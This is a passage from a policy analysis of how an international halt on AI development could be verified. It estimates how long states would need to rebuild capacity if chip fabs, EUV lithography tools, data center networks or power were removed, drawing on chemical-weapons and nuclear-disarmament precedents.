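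Syria is also an exception to the rule that each state pays for its own disarmament. It lacks some of the protective equipment, transport and expertise needed to secure and destroy what inspectors find, so the OPCW has listed these needs for other countries willing to help.

Inspectors had realized early that Syria's declaration was wrong. From 2014 onward they raised 26 issues with it and settled only seven. They did not know where to find what Syria had left out, and they made their largest discoveries only once a new government gave them access to sites, records and former weapons experts. An AI agreement could get stuck in the same way if sales records showed that a country had more chips than it declared but its government would not let inspectors search for them.

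### How much harder is it to rearm?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months the convention added to the time a state would need to rearm. The effect probably varies by country. A state with a large chemical industry could take over an ordinary plant, so losing standard buildings and equipment would hardly delay it. It would still have to obtain corrosion-resistant reactors, protective enclosures and filling machines, and then make a new stock of weapons. A state with little chemical industry would have to build or import much more.

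Converting a weapons plant instead of demolishing it may have shortened the rebuild time only a little, because once crews have destroyed the specialized equipment, the plant is supposed to be no more useful for making weapons than the ordinary plants around it. Since a state could start with one of those ordinary plants, the convention could never make rebuilding take longer than it would from there.

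Ordinary plants are also much harder to monitor. At the end of 2024, members had 5,072 industrial sites subject to inspection, and the OPCW inspected 200 that year. It concentrates on the most sensitive sites, and visited 11 of the 28 that handle Schedule 1 chemicals but only 137 of the 4,441 in the most general category. At that rate, inspecting every site in the general category once would take about 32 years. Members can also demand an inspection of any suspicious location in another member's territory, declared or not, but none did so in 2024.

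Advanced chipmaking has far fewer plants that could take over.

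## Can chip factories and their lithography machines be capped or removed?

A state that wanted to restart AI chip production would need an advanced fab, equipped with machines that only a few companies can build. It could not take over an ordinary factory, as it could for chemical weapons. Replacing a fab and its machines takes longer than any other part of the rebuild, so removing them would add the most time. Removal would also be expensive, because the same fabs make chips for phones and computers.

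Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data center takes less than one. Amazon has finished some data centers in eight months. After a lithography machine arrives at a new production line, it takes more than another year before the line's chips go on sale, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. A state with no chip factory would therefore need three to four years to get chips, even if it could still buy the machines.

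An idle fab could restart much sooner. Crews would have to restore the supplies of clean air, gas and chemicals and recalibrate the machines, which would take longer if nobody had maintained them. Then they could start processing wafers. A wafer of TSMC's 3-nanometer generation has about 70 layers of lithography, by Patel's count. (Chipmakers name generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) If each layer takes a day to a day and a half, including the steps around it, a wafer spends 10 to 15 weeks in the fab.

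If nobody sold EUV tools anymore, a state would have to develop its own. The industry took 23 years to do this, from the founding of a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first commercial 5-nanometer chips made with EUV in 2020, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Getting from demonstration machines to those chips took 12 to 14 of those years. A state repeating this work could skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as using xenon instead of tin to produce the light.

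The times in the first three rows of the table are rough estimates.

| What the state still has | What it must do | Time until it has new AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A running fab that makes other advanced chips | Switch designs and process new wafers | 3 to 6 months |
| An idle fab with its machines | Restart the fab, then process wafers | 6 to 12 months |
| An empty fab and a supplier of machines | Install machines and bring the line into production | 1 to 2 years |
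| A supplier of machines, but no fab | Build and equip a fab | 3 to 4 years |
| Neither a fab nor a supplier | Recreate EUV lithography | A decade or more |

### How many EUV tools exist

ASML shipped 44 EUV tools in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard model at around 65 tools in 2026. It plans to add 30 percent for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85 a year, and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Patel had expected ASML to reach slightly more than 100 a year only by the end of the decade.

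He estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools before this year's deliveries. A new one sells for $300 million to $400 million. Ten machines of a newer type, High-NA, were running at four customers by mid-2026, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

ASML's sales give a rough idea of where the tools are. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan bought 32 percent of ASML's equipment by value, South Korea 31 percent, China 23 percent and the United States 13 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). China bought older types, because export controls have kept EUV tools out of the country. So most EUV tools are probably in Taiwan and South Korea. If the United States and China agreed to destroy them, other governments would bear most of the direct loss.

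### From tools to chips

An EUV tool prints one layer of a wafer in each pass. Patel assumes it handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year.

He then counts the passes needed to make enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data center. These chips require about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic with 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million passes. Memory and older logic bring the total to about 2 million.

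tools needed = passes needed / passes per tool per year = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to three and a half tools working for a year. The tools would cost about $1.2 billion and the data center about $50 billion.

Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses less power than New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts. A gigawatt can therefore power at least a million H100-equivalents, and probably more with Rubin chips. At a million per gigawatt, one EUV tool supports the production of about 290,000 H100-equivalents a year.

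| EUV tools | H100-equivalents a year if all work on AI chips | Time to make 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 275, roughly today's number | 79 million | Half a day |
| 28, after a 90 percent cut | 8 million | 5 days |
| 3.5 | 1 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 290,000 | 4 months |

These times start when the first finished wafers leave the fab. The lower rows give only a rough guide to scale, since logic and memory chips come from separate plants and a single tool could not serve both. Older tools are also slower than Patel assumes.

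A 90 percent cut would leave 28 tools, which is far too many to prevent a rebuild. They could make about enough AI chips each year to replace those that wear out worldwide. Even if only 12 percent of their output went to AI, roughly AI's share of advanced logic in 2025, they could produce the chips for a 100,000-chip cluster in about five weeks. An agreement would have to remove nearly all the tools to delay a state's rebuild by years.

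### Four ways to limit production

States could cap output, stop deliveries of new tools, remove existing tools or stop servicing them. The added times in the table are estimates for a state that already has a working fab.

| Measure | Added rebuild time | How inspectors could check | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI chips or wafers | 3 to 6 months if AI production has stopped, otherwise almost none | Factory logs, memory deliveries, inspectors at packaging plants | Report good chips as defective, or make AI chips under another name |
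| Freeze on new tools | None | ASML's delivery records and counts of installed tools | Upgrade old tools or buy through front companies |
| Removal or destruction of tools | 1 to 2 years if ASML still sells tools, a decade or more if it doesn't and older machines are also gone | Serial numbers, then inspectors at the destruction | Hide spare parts, or use older lithography |
| Withdrawal of servicing | None at first, then more as machines deteriorate | Service visits, parts shipments and factory output | Stockpile parts, strip spare machines or hire former engineers |

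A cap leaves every machine in place, so its main benefit is preventing states from building up a large reserve of chips before they quit the halt. Power readings would help inspectors only a little. According to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*, an EUV tool uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year (an average of about 1.2 megawatts), so a meter can confirm that a tool is off. But it can't show whether a running tool is printing phone chips or AI chips.

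Inspectors would have to follow the wafers from the start of production to the packaging plant. A fab that makes 5 million good AI chips a year could hide 50,000 of them by reporting 1 percent as defective. To prevent this, inspectors could count the rejects, test a sample and watch the rest being shredded. A cap on all advanced wafers would be easier to check, because inspectors would not need to tell AI chips from other products, but it would also cut the supply of phone chips.

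A freeze on deliveries after 2026 would hold the world's stock of EUV tools at about 340, compared with about 535 by the end of 2028 under ASML's plans. It would let states that already have fabs carry on as before but prevent other states from starting. ASML could still make installed tools faster through upgrades, which heise online reports customers are keen to buy, so the agreement would have to ban upgrades too.

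Buyers have found ways around US controls on chipmaking equipment. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes substitute Chinese companies that could receive American equipment when restricted companies could not. Front companies would find it harder to evade a worldwide freeze, because inspectors could check every delivery of an EUV tool, not only those to certain buyers.

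Removing EUV lithography tools would be easier to verify than removing AI chips. Only a few hundred exist, all made by ASML, whose engineers help maintain them, so the company's records should give inspectors an almost complete list. Crews might not need to destroy all of a tool's more than 100,000 components. The mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes, take months to produce and align (Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). Destroying the mirrors and the light source would leave a buyer with little that works. Inspectors would also have to find the spare parts, which are easier to hide than a whole machine.

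Destroying the tools while ASML stayed open would achieve much less. ASML makes 65 a year, or four in about three weeks, so a state that could buy them would wait mainly for installation and the first wafers. A longer delay requires closing ASML's production line and its main suppliers. Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and ASML makes another major module in Connecticut, so the American government would have to agree to the closures, as would the Dutch and German governments.

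Suppliers could stop servicing the machines, which would not require seizing anything. ASML reports that its local teams solve about 95 percent of machine problems, which suggests that chipmakers depend heavily on them. Without this help, yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which gives no source for the estimate. A cheating state could make the chips for one large training run well before yields fell.

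American lawmakers have proposed a version of this measure aimed at China. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would restrict servicing, spare parts and technical support for machines already installed at five Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States applied its own rules to foreign equipment. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November.

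Critics quoted in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) fear that Chinese companies would take apart, modify and copy their machines. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough older ASML machines for three years of expansion. A state that expected to lose its service contracts could stockpile spare parts in the same way. ASML's finance chief said a complete servicing ban in China would reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

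### Why the draft treaty is stricter on equipment than on chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let AI chip production continue under inspection. Article VI would have inspectors monitor memory and logic production, testing, packaging and assembly, then track each new chip until it is installed in a declared data center. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor this way would have to stop making AI chips. Monitoring of a plant would end once inspectors were satisfied that its owner had closed or repurposed it.

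Members could normally expect approval to sell AI chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would require consensus on the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. They particularly want to prevent a country from joining, building up a supply chain and then withdrawing.

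This would let China block every EUV tool that ASML wanted to send to South Korea for making AI chips, and let the United States block any sale to China. If the two governments disagreed about every delivery, deliveries of new tools would stop, even though neither government had formally proposed a freeze.

The rule could also be easy to evade. The draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to make AI chips, and it does not restrict sales of other chipmaking equipment between members. A company might buy an EUV tool for phone chips and later use it to make AI chips. To prevent this, the annex, which has not been written, would have to cover any machine that can make AI chips, whatever the buyer's stated purpose.

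Scher and colleagues also consider banning AI chip production if monitoring proves unworkable. They prefer to let production continue because the chips have valuable uses and because inspectors would still have to visit fabs under a ban to confirm that they made only other products. Inspectors could currently recognize AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their matrix multiplication circuits.

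### The same fabs make phone and computer chips

AI's share of advanced wafers varies by process generation. Overall it was 12 percent in 2025, so closing fabs indiscriminately that year would have removed about seven units of other production for each unit of AI logic. The share is rising quickly. Patel says Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. His interviewer says that, by Patel's own figures, Nvidia will have around 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

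Apple used most of that capacity until recently but is moving to the 2-nanometer generation, which Patel says currently suits only mobile chips. For a few years, governments could therefore close 3-nanometer lines with less harm to phone makers than the overall share suggests. AI designers will probably move to 2 nanometers later, and those lines would then pose the same problem.

Replacing 275 EUV tools would cost roughly $80 billion to $110 billion at current prices. The losses to people who use the chips would probably be much larger. If states cut advanced logic production by 90 percent and banned AI chips, other customers would get about 11 percent of their 2025 supply. They would have to keep old devices longer or return to older chips, such as the 7-nanometer generation, which TSMC started producing in 2018 and which chipmakers can produce without EUV.

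Huawei's phones give some idea of what consumers could still buy. In October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu said that China's chip industry still used deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). He said that a phone's main processor benefits most from advanced production and that other components need it less. Huawei had launched a new range of expensive phones that month. This partly supports Krueger's view that consumers would lose little, but DUV lines could not immediately supply the whole world, and making advanced chips with them costs more.

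High-bandwidth memory and packaging lines are narrower targets than fabs, since AI takes most of their output. But Patel describes packaging as much simpler than making the chips, and new lines take less time to build than a fab. Closing the existing lines might add only a year or so to the rebuild. A state could shorten that delay by storing packaged chips or memory stacks before it quit the halt.

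Memory would be slower to replace if states also closed the plants that make memory wafers. The data center in Patel's example needs about 170,000 of these wafers and a third as many 3-nanometer logic wafers. Those plants can also make memory for phones and PCs, so closing them would cause the same problem. Memory makers are also buying more EUV tools, so inspectors would have to count tools at their plants as well as at TSMC's. Samsung recently ordered about 20 for one plant, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

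### What China has made without EUV tools

The Netherlands blocked the first sale of an EUV tool to China in 2019, under American pressure. SMIC still produced 7-nanometer chips by exposing each wafer several times with DUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes this to ASML machines that China stockpiled before export controls tightened, rather than to domestic lithography. Most of China's leading-edge production was still at around 7 nanometers in April 2026, according to The Korea Herald.

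Huawei uses this production for its Ascend AI chips, so it could still supply 100,000 H100-equivalents in a little over two months if every EUV tool in the world were destroyed. China would give up no machines and would have one of the largest remaining AI chip industries, so the United States would almost certainly insist on including DUV tools.

Including DUV machines would make the measure much larger. IO+ reports that more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China alone. ASML can make around 130 immersion machines a year. These are the most capable type of DUV machine and focus light through a layer of water. Removing DUV machines would affect far more ordinary chip production than removing EUV machines. An agreement could leave the less capable DUV machines in place, but negotiators would have to decide which ones could make useful AI chips with repeated exposures.

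China has also started to build its own immersion DUV machines, Reuters reported in July 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at about five machines a year. The AI Futures Project expects China to need until the mid-2030s to make 7-nanometer chips on domestic machines at commercial scale, but it bases this forecast mainly on how long one company, ASML, took.

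An EUV machine has proved harder to build. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. According to Jacobs's summary of the report, the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In October 2026, a Chinese startup presented another EUV light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, writes that the light source still performs far below what a factory needs, and experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

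The AI Futures Project forecasts commercial EUV production in China in the late 2030s, close to 20 years after the Dutch government blocked the first sale. That supports the estimate that rebuilding the industry from very little would take a decade or more. But the forecast is for large-scale production that can compete on cost, and a state trying to train one prohibited model would need much less. Four homemade EUV machines, each working at a tenth of the speed of ASML's, could still support production of about 115,000 H100-equivalents a year if enough of the chips worked.

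China also had help that an agreement could take away. The Shenzhen team used parts from old ASML machines, some of which Chinese buyers had found at auctions, and employed former ASML engineers. China could keep buying DUV machines, and its fabs could test new equipment on real wafers. A state rebuilding after a worldwide shutdown might have none of these advantages. But if owners had sold their retired tools instead of destroying them, that state could start with the same kind of second-hand parts as the Shenzhen team.

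## What does taking data centers apart add?

A state that still has its AI chips can resume training once it has a data center with enough power and fast links between the chips. It doesn't need a fab or a lithography machine. Governments could therefore keep the chips and slow a restart by removing network equipment, spreading the chips over many sites, or dismantling power and cooling. If the chips survive, these measures would add between a few weeks and about a year to the rebuild, or longer if new power equipment is slow to arrive. They would probably add nothing if the chips and the fabs were gone too.

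### Why training needs fast links

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of the data, calculates how each weight should change, and exchanges these changes with the other groups so that the copies stay the same. The changes take up about as much space as the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a group of 128 chips training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, would have to send about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second, and receive as much.

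A group that answers users' questions exchanges only text with the outside world. Models process text as tokens (words or parts of words), and each token fits into 17 bits. At 40,000 tokens a second, the group would receive 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between groups as serving users does.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between machines in a tiny cluster of two machines with two chips each, connected by ordinary Ethernet. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while running a finished model sent about 10 kilobytes a second, a 100,000-fold difference.

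Governments could use this gap to prevent training without switching the chips off. Crews would remove or slow the links between groups and leave the links inside each group in place.

### Which links to remove

| Links | What they connect | What removing them prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a server or rack | Roughly 8 to 72 chips | Training large models, and running them efficiently |
| Between racks | Thousands of chips in one building | Training large models quickly |
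| Between sites | Data centers in different places | Training runs too big for one site |

Cutting the links inside servers would stop some existing models from running, so it doesn't suit a halt that keeps those models in use. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, doesn't fit in a server with eight H100s at its normal precision, so running it requires fast links among more than eight of these chips.

Cutting only the links between sites would achieve little. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents in one building could train a frontier model without any outside link. The network between racks is therefore the most useful target.

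The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines share more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit however they were connected, so their owner couldn't avoid inspection by unplugging network switches.

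Scher and Thiergart suggest a much lower limit for preventing training, 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second between groups of 128 chips. They adapt an idea called the "fixed set", in which manufacturers build chips to communicate quickly only within a small group. Their version would use special network equipment, so it could work with existing chips. They rate its feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that building the limit into the chips themselves would probably take several years but would be more robust.

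Over such a slow link, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group of chips would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A cheating owner might use those periods to exchange training updates. At Llama's training pace, each group would complete nearly 28,000 training steps between exchanges, far more than the few hundred that researchers have tried, so their copies of the model would probably drift too far apart to combine well. Inspectors could reduce the danger further by letting data in during the fast period but not out.

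### Training over slow links

Researchers have spent several years trying to train models without fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that connect their own distant clusters from communities that pool chips over the internet. A state that wanted to cheat would resemble the companies, since it would own all the chips and could lay its own cables.

The best-known method, DiLoCo, lets each group train alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges updates with the others. Developers can also compress the updates by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. The table combines Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test with projects described in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

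| Project | Model size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion weights | Groups trained alone for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates |
| Pluralis Protocol Model | 8 billion | Developers split the model's layers among machines and compressed the traffic up to 100-fold |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | More than 800 machines generated practice answers for further training of an existing model |
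| Covenant72B | 72 billion | Still in training in December 2025, on a network about 300 times slower than a frontier data center |
| Two-machine test of 2026 | 8 billion | DiLoCo cut traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models, such as Grok 4. It expects these projects to remain behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. But it considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. That should worry inspectors, because a government with a large stock of chips doesn't face the same shortage.

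Slow links make training less efficient. To reach the same performance, a DiLoCo run with eight groups needs about 1.5 times as much computation as a run with one. Epoch AI extrapolates this to about six times for 10,000 groups, but calls the estimate naive.

The same extrapolation gives a rough estimate of how much time dispersal would add if the sites kept ordinary internet connections. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 58 days for a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If owners divided the cluster among 10 sites, the run would need about 1.6 times as much computation and take three months. If they divided it among about 780 sites with 128 chips each, the run would need 3.7 times as much computation as on the single cluster and take seven months. Dispersal would therefore add between one and five months, provided the state didn't bring the chips back together.

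Limits on bandwidth would slow the run much more. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart assume that groups could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Each group would then need about 13 megabytes a second, which a good business internet connection can provide but a 1-megabit link can't. The table applies their method to the 58-day run. The right-hand column combines the strongest results they cite, which are 500 steps between exchanges and 117-fold compression.

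| Limit between groups | Training traffic falls 10,000-fold | Training traffic falls 58,500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 days | 58 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 2.1 years | 4 months |
| 125 kilobytes a second | 17 years | 2.8 years |

The times leave out the extra computation that distributed training needs, which makes them too short. The right-hand column is also optimistic for the cheater because it assumes that two results would hold together at frontier scale, and nobody knows whether they would. The 500-step result came from a model with only 150 million weights, and the compression result came from adjusting a finished model.

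The middle row matters because Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second for their small cluster, eight times the 125-kilobyte limit. They needed room for image generation, which peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A 128-chip group that generated images for many users might need more. An agreement could keep the tighter limit for most groups and more closely inspect those that generate images.

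Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that their limit remained effective against DiLoCo. At 1 megabyte a second, the 100 gigabytes of traffic in their DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours to send, compared with nearly four months for the 10 terabytes of ordinary training. They call interconnect limits promising but acknowledge that the limits have major downsides and that their prototype is unrealistic. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term value of such limits "increasingly questionable", because DeepMind researchers have already cut the bandwidth needed for training by a factor of a hundred. Both judgments can be right, because the limits discussed here are low enough to remain effective after a hundredfold cut, but another cut of that size would leave little protection.

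A change in how models are trained could be harder to counter. Developers increasingly have a model attempt many problems and then train it on its best answers. Generating the answers is ordinary use of a model, which bandwidth limits are supposed to allow. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took four times as much computing as training on them. A state could generate the answers on declared chips and do the remaining fifth of the computing on a smaller hidden cluster. It would have to get the answers out of the data center, but text takes up little space.

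Companies also have a commercial reason to keep improving distributed training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that five gigawatts of power are hard to find in one place but easier across several counties or states. A halt that stopped large training runs everywhere would remove much of that incentive.

### How long would reassembly take?

These limits apply only while the owner respects them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could break them very easily after a change of policy, and give the American withdrawal from the Iran deal as an example. They say an agreement meant to last decades would need something more permanent than network equipment.

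Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips needs three cables per chip, including those between switches, and technicians can connect 10,000 cables a day. Recabling would take a month, and testing might take a few more weeks. If the state had kept the switches in a warehouse, removing them would have added one to two months to its rebuild time.

Destroying the switches would force the state to find replacements. Ordinary cloud data centers also use switches and optical parts, so it could take them from those. The table shows how much the rebuilding time depends on such shortcuts. The waiting times are assumptions and would vary between countries.

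| Missing item | Assumed wait for a new one | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and copper cables | 3 to 6 months | Take them from ordinary data centers |
| Optical parts for longer links | 3 to 12 months | Take them from data centers or telecom companies |
| Large transformers | 1 to 3 years | Use a utility's spares or move some from a factory |
| High-capacity power connection | 1 to 5 years | Reuse the old connection or divert another customer's power |

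Some of these waits are longer than the eight months to a year that companies need to build a data center. But companies can order transformers and apply for power before construction starts, so those building times may not include the whole wait. A state that had planned its exit could also order and apply early, perhaps by requesting equipment for a permitted data center or a steelworks.

A government trying to rebuild quickly might not need a new power connection. It could shut down part of an aluminum smelter and put the chips next to it, though it would still have to install cooling and power conversion equipment. Epoch AI compares the largest planned data centers with aluminum smelters, one of which, in Bahrain, uses 1.6 gigawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about a tenth of that.

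| Measure | Likely addition to rebuild time if the chips survive | What happens to users during the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Remove network equipment and store it | 1 to 2 months | Text services continue |
| Remove network equipment and destroy it | 2 to 12 months | Text services continue |
| Disperse the chips over many sites | 1 to 5 months | Most services continue at higher cost |
| Dismantle power and cooling | 8 to 12 months, longer if transformers are scarce | Services on those chips stop |

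Dismantling power and cooling adds the most time, but its advantage over storage is smaller than it appears in the table. A state that has locked its chips in a warehouse already needs about two months to reinstall them, and it could do some of that work while electricians finished the building. Removing network equipment disrupts users much less. Governments that want to preserve chatbots and other services would probably start with that and accept the shorter delay.

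### Checking cables, power and heat

Inspectors could look at switches and cables without seeing a company's data, code or model weights. Scher and Thiergart propose random visits, cameras, and switches whose position shows whether a link is fast or slow. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radio links, because a connection of 500 megabits a second, about as fast as a 5G phone's, could let a group take part in distributed training. A metal enclosure around each group could block radio signals.

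Measuring traffic would take less hardware than replacing switches. In the scheme Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, the data center's owner installs monitoring software supplied by the inspectors, who check the readings against a limit. The owner has to promise that the software covers every link and that nobody has altered the results, although secure hardware could provide stronger evidence. Measuring traffic also adds no rebuild time, because the fast network stays in place.

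Satellites can show a new building, a substation or cooling equipment, but not cables. Thermal images can show that a site is giving off heat. A 100,000-chip cluster in one place gives off about 160 megawatts of heat. Split among 780 sites, it would give off about 0.2 megawatts at each, which an ordinary commercial building could hide. According to Scher and Thiergart, power readings are unlikely to distinguish training from permitted use when a government is trying to disguise the training.

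The measures give different amounts of warning. Rebuilding a power supply may be visible from space for months. Recabling happens indoors, so if inspectors lose access, other states will know something is wrong but may not know whether technicians are connecting racks. They would have about three months to find out and respond, a month during the recabling and 58 days during the run.

### Why dispersal makes chips harder to count

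Dispersal would slow training, but it would also undermine the baseline declaration. Dividing 43 million H100-equivalents into groups of 128 would create about 336,000 sites. Even if inspectors visited 20,000 sites a year, a hundred times as many as the OPCW, they would need almost 17 years to see every site once, and owners could move chips between visits.

Scher and colleagues instead want AI chips kept concentrated. Their draft agreement forbids states from spreading chips over so many places that inspectors can't monitor them, and lets its technical body order further consolidation. Its inspection rules might require that a team be able to reach each large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. Concentrated chips are easier to monitor and easier for other states to disable if their owner breaks the agreement.

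Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many small sites train a model together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends adding whistleblower programs, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. A memory limit would help because a small group of chips needs enough memory to hold its share of the model.

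States could get most of the benefit of dispersal by separating the chips' networks while keeping the chips together. One monitored building could hold 780 isolated groups of chips, and inspectors could count all 100,000 in one place. The owner would then need a month of cabling to get a working cluster. With 780 separate sites, it would also have to move the chips or accept a slower training run.

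## What was left after South Africa, Libya and Iraq gave up their weapons programs?

Between 1991 and 2004, inspectors had to work out whether three countries had given up their entire nuclear weapons programs. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it invited inspectors in, Iraq had to accept inspections after losing a war, and Libya gave up its program under pressure. Kelley, a weapons engineer who inspected all three, compares them in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). None of the countries restarted its program, so any estimate of how fast it could have done so is an inference.

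### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had six finished nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh when its government stopped production in November 1989, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The devices used a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Between March and September 1991, crews melted down the uranium and moved it from the weapons plant, known as Circle, to the atomic energy corporation's site at Pelindaba, about 15 kilometers away. South Africa joined the NPT that July but did not reveal that it had built bombs until March 24, 1993, the day after staff finished destroying the program's documents.

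The rest of the dismantling was less thorough. Kelley (2020) reports in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the weapons, without their uranium, stayed intact at Circle until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the program. Workers then cut up the gun barrels but kept the pieces, which could have served as models for new ones. They stored other parts undamaged. An independent auditor had checked the return of the uranium but not the destruction of anything else.

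Inspectors therefore had no bombs to count. They instead calculated whether South Africa could have made more weapons-grade uranium than it declared. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so:

uranium-235 fed into the plant = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted waste + losses

If a government hides some of the product, the right side is too small. South Africa's figures did not balance at first. Inspectors went through thousands of operating records and technical reports, some of which described chemical losses specific to that plant, until ordinary errors in old records could explain the remaining gap. They also estimated how much the plant could have produced while it was running, and the result was consistent with the declaration.

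For the weapons themselves, inspectors compared handwritten dismantling lists with the log books in which workers had recorded how they built each device. They checked the numbers on surviving parts against both. Nobody had kept records of dismantling the demonstration device, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments. The IAEA still found no sign that the declaration was false and had no information pointing to undeclared sites.

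The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognize its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. They applied a similar test to two shafts in the Kalahari desert that had been dug for underground explosions, which crews filled with sand and concrete. An AI agreement could apply the same standard to chips and lithography machines, so that no state could save time by repairing destroyed equipment.

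South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium. Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and another 55 kilograms enriched to 80 percent. Much of it went to the Safari-1 research reactor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015). The reactor switched to low-enriched fuel by 2008, but South Africa kept using its stock to make medical isotopes, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). A minister confirms that the country still has some of the uranium in Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). According to an official answer published by the People's Assembly, a South African parliamentary website, the country has neither diluted the uranium nor sent it abroad, and the IAEA monitors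 it remotely around the clock.

Until 1993, South Africa could probably have rearmed within months. Crews had taken just under six months to remove and melt the uranium from all the devices, and recasting enough for one bomb should have taken less time. South Africa would then have needed new gun barrels and other parts, which were the easier part of the work. The first stage of the enrichment plant had opened in 1974, but the country did not have enough uranium for a bomb until the second half of 1979. Because it kept the uranium, it would not have had to repeat those five years of work. A state that kept its AI chips for permitted work would likewise still have the part that takes longest to replace.

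### Libya's imported program

Libya had worked secretly on enrichment since the early 1980s and planned to use thousands of centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today. It bought the technology from the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had a network of suppliers in several countries. A Malaysian company made many of the parts. In October 2003 the United Kingdom and others intercepted a large shipment of parts on its way to Libya, and that December Libya announced it would give up its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programs.

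Libya also handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, which it described as an unsolicited gift from Pakistan. Western intelligence agencies had followed Libya's dealings with Khan closely but had not known about the drawings.

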